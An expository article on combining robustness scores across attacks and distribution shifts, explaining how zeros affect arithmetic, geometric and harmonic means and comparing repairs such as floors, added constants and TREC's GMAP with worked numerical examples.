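# Averaging robustness scores across attacks and distribution shifts when some scores are zero

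## What one zero does to three kinds of mean

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps working when someone tampers with its inputs or its surroundings change. Researchers run a test for each kind of tampering or change, then usually average the scores to rank models. The average may be an arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean, and on many sets of results the choice makes little difference. But if a model scores zero on one test, the arithmetic mean drops a little, while the geometric and harmonic means drop to zero, however well the model did on the other tests.

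### The table behind the average

The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each condition, meaning one attack or one changed setting at a fixed strength. Every model faces the same conditions. Each entry is a robustness score, the share of inputs or trials that the model still gets right under that condition, from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100%). A model's average combines the scores in its row.

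Before any averaging, an evaluator has to choose which aspect of performance should hold steady and which disturbances it should hold steady against. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness rules under the European Union's AI Act, calls these choices the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". The first determines what the entries measure, and the second determines the columns.

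Some columns are attacks, in which an attacker typically starts from an input the model handles correctly and searches for a change that makes it err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an early guide to testing defences, defines the resulting "adversarial examples" as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into error. Researchers usually limit the size of the change, for instance by forbidding the attacker to alter any pixel by more than ε.

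Other columns are distribution shifts, which involve no attacker. The test data or surroundings differ from those in training, for example because of fog or a new camera position. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot arms, formally defines a shift as a transformation of the set of test situations that keeps the task and the criterion for success the same.

Attacks and distribution shifts can both produce zeros when they are severe enough. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to check that loosening the cap on an attack never reduces the attacker's successes, and that removing the cap brings accuracy down to 0%, since an unlimited attacker can replace the picture with one of a different class. If accuracy stays above 0% without a cap, the attack has a bug. A shift destroys information without aiming at errors, so an image classifier in very thick fog drifts towards chance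 level, the score it would get by guessing (10% with ten equally common classes). Shifts produce zeros on tasks where guessing never works, such as putting a can in a basket with a robot arm.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides a real table of this sort, with 17 robot policies (the models that steer the arm) as rows and six categories of shift as columns. In the disturbed-execution category, which contains a single shift, nine policies succeed 0.0% of the time. Two others succeed more than 70% of the time, so the task remained possible.

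Rescaling can also create a zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, rescales each metric so that the best organisation gets one and the worst gets zero, whatever its raw score.

### Three means and the family they belong to

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for one model's scores under n conditions. Then:

- the arithmetic mean is A = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n;
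- the geometric mean is G = (x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n);
- the harmonic mean is H = n/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all transform every score, take the ordinary average of the transformed scores, and then undo the transformation on the result. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009), a survey of rules for combining scores, calls means built this way "quasi-arithmetic" and describes them as perhaps the most common definition of a mean. The geometric mean uses the logarithm as its transformation, the harmonic mean uses the reciprocal, and the arithmetic mean leaves the scores unchanged.

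If the transformation is a power, xᵖ, the recipe gives the family of power means:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The exponent p works like a dial. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean and at p = −1 the harmonic. It breaks down at p = 0 itself, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which therefore takes that place. As p goes to minus infinity, Mₚ approaches the lowest score in the row, the model's worst-case score. Turning the dial down never raises the result, so

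A ≥ G ≥ H ≥ worst-case score,

and for positive scores the four are equal only when all the scores are the same.

The recipe also shows when a single zero makes the whole mean zero. As a score approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and its reciprocal to plus infinity. The average of the transformed scores goes to the same infinity, whatever the other scores are, and undoing the transformation then gives zero. The same happens for every negative exponent. (Strictly, 1/0 is undefined, so the harmonic mean of a row containing a zero is zero only as a limit, and software may return an error instead.) With a positive exponent, the transformed score stays finite, so a zero lowers the mean without forcing it to zero. For the scores 1, 0.75 and 0, the power mean with p = ½ is 0.387, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.583.

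*VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce short video dramas, shows how the means differ using two invented sets of scores, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05). The scores represent aspects of video quality, but the arithmetic is the same for robustness conditions. The table below also includes the second set with its 0.05 replaced by zero, and a mediocre model that scores 0.3 on every condition.

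| Scores under three conditions | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.600 | 0.335 | 0.134 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0.75, 0 | 0.583 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The mediocre model ranks last by arithmetic mean, third by geometric mean (just behind the model with the 0.05), and second by harmonic mean. The models in the second and third rows differ by five points on one condition. That difference lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.017 and reduces the other two means to zero.

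Different means can rank systems differently even when no score is zero. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, compared the arithmetic and harmonic means of processor benchmark results for more than 9,000 computers and found them strongly correlated overall. Yet an NEC server had a 19% higher harmonic mean than a Supermicro server, despite a slightly lower arithmetic mean.

### How far one condition can move each mean

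Suppose a model's score under condition i rises by a tiny amount while its other scores stay put. How much does each mean rise?

For the arithmetic mean the rate is 1/n, whichever condition it is. For the geometric mean, take logarithms, which turns the definition into ln G = (ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ)/n. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ gives (1/G) · ∂G/∂xᵢ = 1/(n·xᵢ), and so

∂G/∂xᵢ = G/(n·xᵢ).

For the harmonic mean, start from n/H = 1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ. Differentiating both sides gives (n/H²) · ∂H/∂xᵢ = 1/xᵢ², and so

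∂H/∂xᵢ = H²/(n·xᵢ²).

Both results divide by the score under condition i, and the harmonic one divides by its square, so a small score means a large effect. For the row (1, 0.75, 0.05), the rates are as follows.

| Score that changes | Effect on arithmetic mean | Effect on geometric mean | Effect on harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.23 | 2.41 |

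Each figure is the number of points the mean gains per point gained on that condition. The weakest condition accounts for a third of the arithmetic mean's total sensitivity, about 90% of the geometric mean's and over 99% of the harmonic mean's. This share is called the condition's score weight. The same term is used for a condition's share of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean's denominator, which for the 0.05 condition is 20 out of 22.33, or about 90%. In the geometric and harmonic means, these weights result from the scores rather than from a deliberate choice, and they change from model to model.

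Nematallah describes the same facts in terms of which changes count as equal. Under the arithmetic mean, equal absolute changes count equally, so a five-point change has the same effect at any starting score. Under the geometric mean, equal relative changes count equally, so going from 1% to 2% has the same effect as going from 40% to 80%. Under the harmonic mean, equal changes in the reciprocals count equally.

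The geometric and harmonic means approach zero differently as the lowest score falls. The harmonic mean of n scores can never exceed n times the lowest, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to that score. The geometric mean falls much more slowly at first, then drops steeply near zero. Suppose a model is perfect on nine of ten conditions and gets one input in a thousand right on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 0.900, its geometric mean 0.501 and its harmonic mean 0.0099. If it gets that one input wrong too, the arithmetic mean is still 0.900 to three decimals and the harmonic mean falls by only about 0.01, to zero, but the geometric mean drops from 0.501 to zero.

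A single zero can lower the arithmetic mean by only a limited amount, which Nematallah puts at 10% when there are ten values. For robustness scores, this is safest to read as ten percentage points, because each score contributes at most 1/n to the mean. The loss can be a larger fraction of the mean itself if the score that fell to zero was the model's best.

### A zero that every model shares

A fourth condition might be so harsh that every model scores zero on it. Adding it to the three-condition table multiplies each arithmetic mean by 3/4, since the sum stays the same and the divisor goes from three to four. The means 0.600, 0.583 and 0.300 become 0.450, 0.4375 and 0.225, so the gaps between models narrow, but their order cannot change.

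Every model in the table now has a geometric mean, harmonic mean and worst-case score of zero. A model that gets 60% right on the other three conditions ties with one that gets 30% right. *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros* (2018) states more generally that the geometric mean of a data set containing a zero gives no information about the non-zero values.

This is a problem when the mean is used to rank systems. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) re-ranked leaderboards for language-processing systems using geometric and harmonic means. It left out the median and the mode because, with only about ten scores per system, they can give competing systems the same result. The geometric and harmonic means have a worse version of this problem when all the systems share a zero, because then they all tie.

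The tie is also fragile. If the model that scores 0.3 on every original condition gets one input in a thousand right on the new condition, while the others stay at zero, its geometric mean becomes 0.072 and its harmonic mean 0.004. It then ranks first, ahead of a model that scores twice as high on each original condition. The gap between 0.001 and 0 determines this ranking even if it comes from which inputs happened to be in the test rather than a real difference in robustness.

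Dropping the shared condition restores the old ranking under all three means, but the summary then leaves out a failure common to every model, which may be the most important result in the table.

### Accuracy or error rate

Researchers could just as well fill the table with error rates, replacing each score x with 1 − x, so that lower is better. Papers on attacks often report a similar number, which is how often the attack succeeds.

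Averaging error rates instead of accuracies doesn't change the ranking under the arithmetic mean, because the average error is 1 − A. Under the geometric and harmonic means, the ranking can reverse. The model with accuracies (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has a geometric mean of 0.600, which beats the 0.335 of the model with accuracies (1, 0.75, 0.05). Their error rates are (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.25, 0.95), with geometric means of 0.4 and 0. The second model now ranks higher, and its score looks perfect even though it gets 95% of inputs wrong under one condition.

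The reversal does not depend on the perfect score. If that score is 0.99 instead of 1, the uneven model's geometric mean error is 0.133, still far better than the other model's 0.4, but its geometric mean accuracy is still worse, at 0.334 compared with 0.600. This happens because the geometric mean responds to ratios. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% halves it, but raises accuracy only from 98% to 99%, a relative increase of about 1%. So a geometric mean of accuracies depends heavily on scores near 0, while a geometric mean of errors depends heavily on scores near 1. The harmonic mean has a stronger form of the same asymmetry.

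These means depend on where zero lies. *Aggregation functions for decision making* notes that on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, only multiplying every value by a constant leaves the measurement essentially the same. Converting accuracy to error moves zero to the other end of the scale. Subtracting the chance level from every score would also move it, and could turn an unremarkable 10% into zero.

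### Whether one strength should make up for another failure

The choice of mean depends on whether good performance under one condition should make up for failure under another. *The Token Efficiency Index* therefore computes its ranking with both an arithmetic and a geometric mean. Under the arithmetic mean, an organisation can offset a poor result on one metric with a good result on another. Where the geometric mean gives a sharply different result, the organisation's apparent efficiency depended on this offsetting.

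The sensitivity formulas give the gain on one condition needed to offset a one-point loss on another. Under the arithmetic mean, that gain is always one point. Under the geometric mean, it is the ratio of the score that rises to the score that falls, and under the harmonic mean it is the square of that ratio. If the model with scores (1, 0.75, 0.05) loses a point on its weakest condition, it needs to gain about 15 points on the 0.75 condition to keep the same geometric mean. To keep the same harmonic mean it needs about 225, which is more than the scale allows. Once the weak score reaches zero, no gain elsewhere can restore either of these two means.

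Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, argue for a "non-compensatory" rule. Their score combines four signals about whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer, and they regard each signal as necessary. If three signals are at 0.9 and the fourth is at zero, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, which they count as a failure of the formula. They derive the geometric mean from a short list of requirements. The score must go to zero when any signal does, and a 1% rise in a signal must raise the score by a fixed percentage set by that signal's weight. Integrating the second requirement, and setting the score to one when every signal is one, leaves only the weighted geometric mean.

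The derivation works, but the second requirement already implies the first. Any rule with a constant positive percentage response is a product of powers, which is zero whenever one factor is zero. The argument therefore gives no independent reason why one zero should make the overall score zero. That reason has to be that every component is necessary, which is only sometimes true of robustness conditions.

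It is not true when the conditions are shifts that a system will meet with known frequencies. Nematallah gives a close parallel from computer caches, where a program's overall hit ratio is the arithmetic mean of the hit ratios for its sections, weighted by the number of memory accesses in each. Similarly, if fog covers 2% of a vehicle's journeys, a zero in fog lowers its overall success rate by at most two percentage points. A geometric mean of zero would greatly underestimate how often the vehicle succeeds.

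An attacker picks the condition, so a high score against nine attacks is no protection if the tenth always works. The worst-case score therefore suits this setting better than any of the three means, and union accuracy, the share of examples a model gets right under every attack, is stricter still. The geometric mean is a poor substitute because, in the ten-condition example, it was 0.501 for a model that an attacker could defeat 999 times in a thousand. Carlini and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is also useful outside security, since random testing can barely distinguish a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails.

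The harmonic mean also suits tasks where failure leads to repeated attempts. If a robot can retry until it succeeds, and its attempts are independent, a success rate of x means it needs 1/x attempts on average. The harmonic mean over equally common conditions is then one divided by the average number of attempts. If one condition has a success rate of zero, the robot retries forever in that condition, so the average is infinite and a harmonic mean of zero is correct.

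Shukla and colleagues object to ranking models by their worst-case score because one badly calibrated component can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues object that it ignores every improvement outside the weakest dimension. Adding conditions can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from models tested on different numbers of attacks are not comparable. The geometric mean is a compromise that gives some credit for the other conditions, as long as no score is zero.

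In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score, on three qualities, the explanations that AI judges write for their verdicts, and combine the scores with a geometric mean. They tested this compromise by editing 2,000 such judgments, some harmfully and some harmlessly, and counting an edit as detected if the combined score fell by more than 0.05.

| Edit | Desired result | Geometric | Arithmetic |
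|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Score falls | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Key issues removed | Score falls | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| Verdict reversed | Score falls | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| True secondary advantage added | Score holds | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Irrelevant true details added | Score holds | 79.5% | 81.5% |

The geometric mean caught two to five points more of the harmful edits and raised two to two and a half points more false alarms. Part of both increases may come from the fixed threshold of 0.05, since a mean that moves further when a component is low will cross it more often, whether or not the edit is harmful. The test also used edits, not attacks or distribution shifts. Still, the sensitivity formulas predict this kind of trade-off, because the geometric mean responds more strongly to one weak score and to any noise in it.

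A single benchmark can also use more than one kind of mean. Zhang and colleagues take the geometric mean of three aspects of video quality, so that a severe defect in one shows up in the total. Before multiplying, they replace very low scores with a small positive floor, so a zero in one aspect does not make the total zero. They average an agent's reliability and honesty arithmetically because they want to keep the information about reliability. Scores of 0.8 and 0 then give 0.4, where a geometric mean would give 0. They also report the honesty score separately so that the average does not hide it.

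## Repairs for a geometric mean that contains zeros

Researchers comparing search engines encountered the problem of zeros in 2004. They wanted a score that would fall sharply when a system failed on some searches. The geometric mean does that, but a single complete failure reduces it to zero, so they replaced zeros with a small constant. Later repairs often use a constant too, and its size can determine which model ranks first.

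### A search competition that stressed failures

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) gives research groups the same documents and search requests, called topics, and compares the ranked lists their systems return. One topic, for example, is how to protect young children from lead poisoning. Voorhees's *Overview of TREC 2004* describes the conference's Robust Track, which concentrated on topics where systems do badly. The track's first edition, in 2003, gave strong evidence that tuning a system for the best average improves results on the topics it already handles well, sometimes at the expense of those it handles badly.

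The 2004 edition used 250 topics, one of which the organisers dropped because no document answered it. They had classed 50 of the topics as difficult because the typical system had done badly on them but at least one system had done well. Fourteen groups submitted 110 runs, each containing one system's results on all the topics. The topics correspond to the conditions in a robustness table.

For each topic, the track measured average precision. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks where the relevant documents appear, counting zero for each relevant document the system never returned. *Common Evaluation Measures*, a TREC appendix, gives an example with four relevant documents at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7, where the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7 and the mean is 0.83. Average precision runs from 0 to 1, as a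 robustness score does, although a robustness score is the share of inputs answered correctly. Average precision is zero exactly when the system returns none of the relevant documents.

Topic scores are usually summarised by mean average precision (MAP), their arithmetic mean. In 2004 the track added a geometric version, GMAP. The TREC appendix illustrates the difference with a system that improves from 0.02 to 0.04 on one topic and slips from 0.40 to 0.38 on another. Its MAP stays at 0.21, while its GMAP rises from 0.089 to 0.123. Robertson (2006), in *On GMAP*, writes that GMAP is meant to emphasise the lower end of the scale, to show where search engines perform poorly.

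The scoring software, trec_eval, replaces any average precision below 0.00001 with 0.00001 before taking logarithms, according to its manual (NIST, 2006). The manual doesn't explain the choice of this floor, but it is close to the lowest nonzero score a system can get. If a system returns 1,000 documents and finds only one of R relevant ones, in last place, its average precision is 1/(1000R). A 2005 run from RMIT University, listed in NIST's *Robust track results*, covered topics with about 131 relevant documents each, for which this minimum is 0.0000076.

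Like GMAP, the measures that the track introduced in 2003 stressed bad topics, but they were unstable, meaning that they could rank systems differently when the evaluator swapped one set of topics for another. They were unstable because a system that does badly on a topic leaves, in Voorhees's words, "so little signal in the sea of noise". Voorhees (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, concluded that GMAP "shows promise" of giving bad topics suitable emphasis while being more stable for the same number of topics. The next year's track used 50 difficult topics, and Voorhees (2006), in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track*, names GMAP as its main measure.

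Ravana and Moffat (2009), in *Score Aggregation Techniques in Retrieval Experimentation*, used past TREC runs to compare the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the median. They found that an adjusted geometric mean ranked systems more consistently than the arithmetic mean when a significant fraction of topic scores was close to zero, and that score standardization achieved the same improvement more consistently.

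Score standardization, which Webber and colleagues proposed in 2008, rescales the scores on each topic before averaging. It subtracts the mean score of a group of systems on that topic and divides by their standard deviation. If three of four systems score zero on a topic and the fourth scores 0.1, each zero becomes −0.58. If only one system scores zero and the others score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the zero becomes −1.67. A zero therefore lowers a system's average more when the other systems scored well on the topic. Zeros need no floor because the method doesn't take logarithms.

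However, a standardized score only measures a system relative to the others, so a model that fails 90% of the time can still score well above average. If every system scores zero on a topic, the standard deviation is also zero and the formula divides by zero. The evaluator must then leave the topic out or give every system the same value.

### Two conditions for a repair

De la Cruz and Kreft, in *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros*, proposed two conditions that any repaired geometric mean should meet:

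- Recovery: if the data contain no zeros, the repaired mean should equal the ordinary geometric mean, or come very close to it.
- Monotonicity: if every value in one data set is greater than the corresponding value in another, its repaired mean must not be lower. In particular, adding zeros to a data set must never raise the result.

The table applies several repairs to a model with scores (0.5, 0.5, 0) and to a slightly better one with scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.01).

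| Repair | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | Recovery | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the zero | 0 | 0.136 | Yes | Yes |
| Drop the zero | 0.500 | 0.136 | Yes | No |
| Habib's formula | 0.420 | 0.136 | Yes | No |
| Replace scores below 0.001 with 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.136 | Yes, if no positive score is below 0.001 | Yes |
| Add 1 to every score, subtract 1 at the end | 0.310 | 0.315 | No | Yes |

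Leaving the zero unchanged satisfies both conditions, so they can rule out bad repairs but cannot show that a repair is useful. A floor also satisfies them if it lies below every positive score. De la Cruz and Kreft do not consider floors, although trec_eval had used one for more than a decade when they wrote.

Habib's formula can raise a model's mean when the model scores zero under an additional condition. For n positive scores and m zeros, it takes the (n + m)th root of the product of the positive scores and multiplies the result by n/(n + m), the share of scores that are positive. Taking the (n + m)th root of a product of only n scores is the same as counting each zero as a one. If the positive scores are low, this raises the mean by more than the factor n/(n + m) lowers it. A model that scores 0.1 under three conditions has a mean of 0.1, but if it also scores zero under a fourth, its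 mean rises to 0.133.

Adding zeros can raise the result of Habib's formula for a whole class of weak models. Write p for the share of positive scores and G for their geometric mean, so that the formula is p·Gᵖ. Its derivative with respect to p is Gᵖ(1 + p·ln G). At p = 1 the derivative is negative when G is below 1/e, or about 0.37, so adding the first few zeros to a long row of positive scores raises the result. In an example by de la Cruz and Kreft, who added zeros to 983 simulated growth rates of bacteria, the mean under Habib's formula kept rising until they had added about 300.

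### Dropping the zeros

Dropping a zero is the same as replacing it with the geometric mean of the model's other scores, so a model's result can fall sharply when it improves from total failure to partial success. For example, if a model improves from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.01), its result falls from 0.5 to 0.136. The result stays below 0.5 until the third score reaches 0.5.

Software can drop zeros without the user noticing. By default, trec_eval ignores topics for which a system returned no documents, and NIST warns that an evaluator will not notice when a system wrongly returns nothing. An option counts those topics as zero instead. Without it, a system could raise its average by returning nothing for the hardest topics.

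An evaluator can avoid the perverse incentive by dropping a condition for all models, so that every model is averaged over the same conditions. But if only some models failed under that condition, dropping it hides a real difference between them.

### Putting a floor under the scores

Suppose a model has n scores, of which k are zero, and the evaluator uses a floor ε that is no higher than any of the positive scores. Write P for the product of the positive scores. Each zero contributes a factor of ε, so the floored geometric mean is

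G_ε = (εᵏ · P)^(1/n) = ε^(k/n) · P^(1/n).

The floor therefore multiplies the result by ε^(k/n), or by ε^(1/n) for each zero. The penalty per zero depends on the number of scores as well as on the floor.

| Floor | Factor per zero, 3 scores | 50 scores | 249 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.022 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

With the 249 topics of the 2004 Robust Track, a zero replaced by TREC's floor of 10⁻⁵ lowers the geometric mean only modestly. With three conditions, the same replacement lowers it by 98%. An evaluator who takes the floor from a long table and uses it in a short one therefore penalizes zeros much more heavily.

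The penalty for falling to zero also depends on the starting score. The RMIT run had a MAP of 0.1598 and a GMAP of 0.0661 over 50 topics. If its score on one topic had dropped from 0.0661 to zero, the run's GMAP would have fallen by 16%, to 0.055, and its MAP by less than 1%.

The formula also shows what happens as the floor shrinks. Compare model A, which has k_A zeros and a product of positive scores P_A, with model B, which has more zeros, k_B, and a product P_B. Model A ranks higher when

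ε^(k_B − k_A) < P_A/P_B.

As ε goes to zero, the left-hand side also goes to zero, while the right-hand side stays fixed. So when the floor ε is small enough, the model with fewer zeros ranks higher, however low its other scores are. The positive scores affect the ranking only between models with the same number of zeros.

Suppose one model scores 1, 0.75 and 0 under three conditions, and a second scores 0.05 under all three. The second model has no zeros, and it ranks higher whenever the floor is below 0.000125/0.75, or about 0.00017. With a floor of 0.001, the first model has a geometric mean of 0.091 and ranks above the second, whose mean is 0.05. With TREC's floor of 10⁻⁵, the first model's mean drops to 0.020 and it ranks below the second. Anyone who wants to rank models by their number of zeros can count the zeros directly, which makes the rule visible to readers.

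Raising the floor reduces the penalty for a zero but erases the differences among scores below the floor. With a floor of 0.1, a model that succeeds 9% of the time gets the same credit as one that never succeeds. Harmonic means have the same problem, and one ranking of coding agents uses a harmonic mean with a floor of 0.001.

### Adding a constant and subtracting it again

Another repair adds a constant c to every score, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts c from the result:

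exp((ln(x₁ + c) + … + ln(xₙ + c))/n) − c.

De la Cruz and Kreft found the version with c = 1 used in fields from epidemiology to marine ecology. They object that the choice of one is arbitrary and that the formula does not recover the ordinary geometric mean. The problem is worse for robustness scores, because adding one barely changes a count of several hundred, but a robustness score never exceeds one. For the scores (1, 0.75, 0.05), which contain no zero, the formula gives 0.543, while the geometric mean is 0.335 and the arithmetic mean is 0.600.

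The result is close to the arithmetic mean because a large constant turns one into the other. When c is much larger than the scores, ln(x + c) is approximately ln c + x/c − x²/(2c²). Averaging this over the scores, undoing the logarithm and subtracting c gives approximately

A − V/(2c),

where A is the arithmetic mean and V the variance of the scores. As c grows, the second term vanishes. So c works as a dial between the geometric mean at zero and the arithmetic mean at infinity, and an evaluator who adds one to scores on a 0–1 scale has already turned it most of the way.

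The next table shows both kinds of constant applied to the model with scores (1, 0.75, 0).

| Constant | Used as a floor | Added, then subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| 0.1 | 0.422 | 0.354 |
| 1 | – | 0.518 |
| 10 | – | 0.575 |

(The last two rows have no floor because it would replace the model's positive scores as well.)

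A model that scores 0.3 under every condition gets 0.300 under either method, for any constant from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1. With a floor, it ranks above the uneven model if the floor is below 0.036, and with an added constant, if the constant is below about 0.052. Otherwise it ranks below. An evaluator who picks 0.01 and one who picks 0.1 will therefore publish opposite rankings of the same results, although neither threshold corresponds to anything about the models' behaviour.

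Flooring scores at a constant and adding that constant to every score give nearly the same result when the constant is tiny, since adding 10⁻⁵ to 0.75 changes almost nothing. The results differ when a model has small positive scores. A floor of 0.01 leaves a score of 0.02 unchanged, whereas adding 0.01 raises it by half, to 0.03.

### Letting the data choose the constant

De la Cruz and Kreft keep the idea of adding and subtracting a constant, but calculate its size from the data. They call the constant δ, and choose it by how much distortion they are willing to accept in the scores that are not zero. The tolerance, written τ here, is the largest acceptable relative error. Their procedure has four steps:

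1. Set the zeros aside and calculate the ordinary geometric mean of the positive scores.
2. Add a trial δ to each positive score, take the geometric mean, and subtract δ. The result is higher than the ordinary mean, and the gap widens as δ grows.
3. Find the largest δ that keeps the gap below τ times the ordinary mean. A computer can do this by repeatedly halving the range in which δ must lie.
4. Bring back the zeros and apply the formula to the full set of scores with this δ.

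The positive scores in (1, 0.75, 0) have a geometric mean of 0.866. With a tolerance of 0.001, the repaired mean of those two scores can reach 0.8669, so δ is about 0.093. The repaired mean of all three scores is then 0.347.

This guarantees recovery to within the tolerance, but the choice of tolerance is still arbitrary. De la Cruz and Kreft plot their method for tolerances of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, which give 0.347, 0.178 and 0.085 for the three scores above. The model ranks ahead of one that scores 0.3 throughout only when the tolerance is 10⁻³. It is hard to see why allowing an error of one part in a thousand on the positive scores should be the right way to set how much a zero counts.

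Short rows cause another problem. If the positive scores are all equal, as in (0.5, 0.5, 0), adding and subtracting δ does not change their geometric mean, so no δ is too large. The same happens if the positive scores are close together, because the gap in step 2 can never exceed the difference between their arithmetic and geometric means. For (1, 0.75, 0), any tolerance above about 1% lets δ grow without limit, and the result approaches the row's arithmetic mean. This would rarely matter for the hundreds of widely spread growth rates in the original example, but a robustness table may have only three or four columns.

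To compare models, de la Cruz and Kreft calculate δ for each data set and use the smallest for all of them. This makes the means comparable, but each model's mean then depends on which others are in the comparison. With a tolerance of 0.001, the model with scores (1, 0.75, 0) beats the one that scores 0.3 throughout, by 0.347 to 0.300. A third model with scores (1, 0.75, 0.05) has a δ of only about 0.0002, because its low but positive score makes its mean very sensitive to an added constant. Using this δ for all three models lowers the first model's mean from 0.347 to 0.055, below the second model's 0.300, although neither model's scores have changed.

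De la Cruz and Kreft acknowledge that their solution depends on the data set, and they call for a universal solution. They also report that the matching measure of spread, a modified geometric standard deviation, can become excessively large when the data contain zeros.

### Constants in recent AI benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2026 handle zeros in different ways. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models understand air traffic control instructions. A model scores 1 for each detail it gets right, such as an aircraft's callsign or assigned altitude, and 0 for each detail it gets wrong. The benchmark combines these scores in a weighted geometric mean, with weights based on how serious 40 air traffic controllers considered each type of mistake. It adds 10⁻⁵ to each score to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

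Because the scores are all 0 or 1, the formula becomes very simple. If L is the share of the total weight that the model gets right, the geometric score for one action is almost exactly

ε^(1 − L), with ε = 10⁻⁵.

When a model hears flight level 240 as 250, L is 0.68 and the geometric score is 0.02. When it makes the less serious error of hearing "ground" as "tower" in the name of the controller to contact, L is 0.92 and the geometric score is 0.39.

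For any ε between 0 and 1, this score rises with L, so changing the constant cannot reorder the results for a single action. This is an advantage of all-or-nothing components. But the benchmark then takes the arithmetic mean of the geometric scores over many actions, and here the constant can change the ranking. A model that gets half of all actions perfectly right and the other half completely wrong scores 0.5. Suppose a second model makes only the minor mistake about the controller's name, but makes it on every action. With ε = 10⁻³ the second model scores 0.58 and ranks higher, while with ε = 10⁻⁵ it scores 0.40 and ranks lower. Chang and colleagues tried different constants and found that their main rankings stayed the same, so their models evidently did not differ in this way.

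The constant ε controls how severe the penalty is, although they write that the score penalises missing details "without introducing a tunable severity coefficient". The altitude mistake that scores 0.02 with their constant would score about 0.11 with ε = 10⁻³ and 0.001 with ε = 10⁻⁹. Their better argument for the harsh penalty is that, on 200 model outputs, the geometric score correlated more strongly with controllers' ratings of how acceptable each output was (0.68) than the linear score L did (0.59).

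*The Token Efficiency Index* uses a much smaller floor, 10⁻⁹, in the geometric mean of its three metrics. The paper correctly states that this has a negligible effect on non-zero scores, but the effect on an organisation with a zero is drastic. An organisation that ranks first on two metrics and last on the third gets a geometric mean of 0.001, which places it below one that scores 0.002 on each metric.

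These zeros come from the index's rescaling, not from failure. The index uses min–max scaling, which subtracts a metric's lowest value from each organisation's value and divides the result by the metric's range. If three organisations reuse 90%, 80% and 70% of their input from a cache, their scaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. If a fourth organisation joins with 50%, the scores become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The third organisation still reuses 70%, but if it has perfect scores on the other two metrics, its geometric mean rises from 0.001 to 0.79, while its arithmetic mean rises only from 0.67 to 0.83.

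The damage is limited because the index's headline score does not use the geometric mean. But applying min–max scaling to robustness scores before taking a geometric mean would give a model an overall score of zero if it did worse than every other model under just one attack, even if it got 70% of inputs right.

An evaluator can also keep the zeros and arrange the calculation so that only a very broad failure makes the final score zero. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare harnesses, the software that passes information to a language model and carries out its actions. On each benchmark, they divide a harness's score with a given model by the best score any harness achieved with that model. They take the arithmetic mean of these ratios over benchmarks, then the geometric mean over models. They use no floor and note that a zero average for any one model makes the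 harness's index zero.

Because the arithmetic mean comes first, a harness gets a zero for a model only if it fails on every benchmark with that model. That zero has a clear meaning, since a harness that cannot work with a model at all is arguably unsuitable for use across models. No combination in their study came near zero on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 difficult programming tasks, where the lowest success rate was 10.6%, for the model Kimi K2.7 with the harness Codex CLI. Chang and colleagues take the geometric mean first, so zeros enter the product frequently and the constant affects the result much more.

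Researchers who need a constant can base it on the precision of their measurements. *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries* (2026) deals with diaries in which people record their day in five-minute units. An activity with zero recorded minutes may still have taken a minute or two. One conventional method therefore replaces each zero with 3.25 minutes, 65% of the smallest amount the diary can record, and shrinks the other entries so that the day still totals 1,440 minutes.

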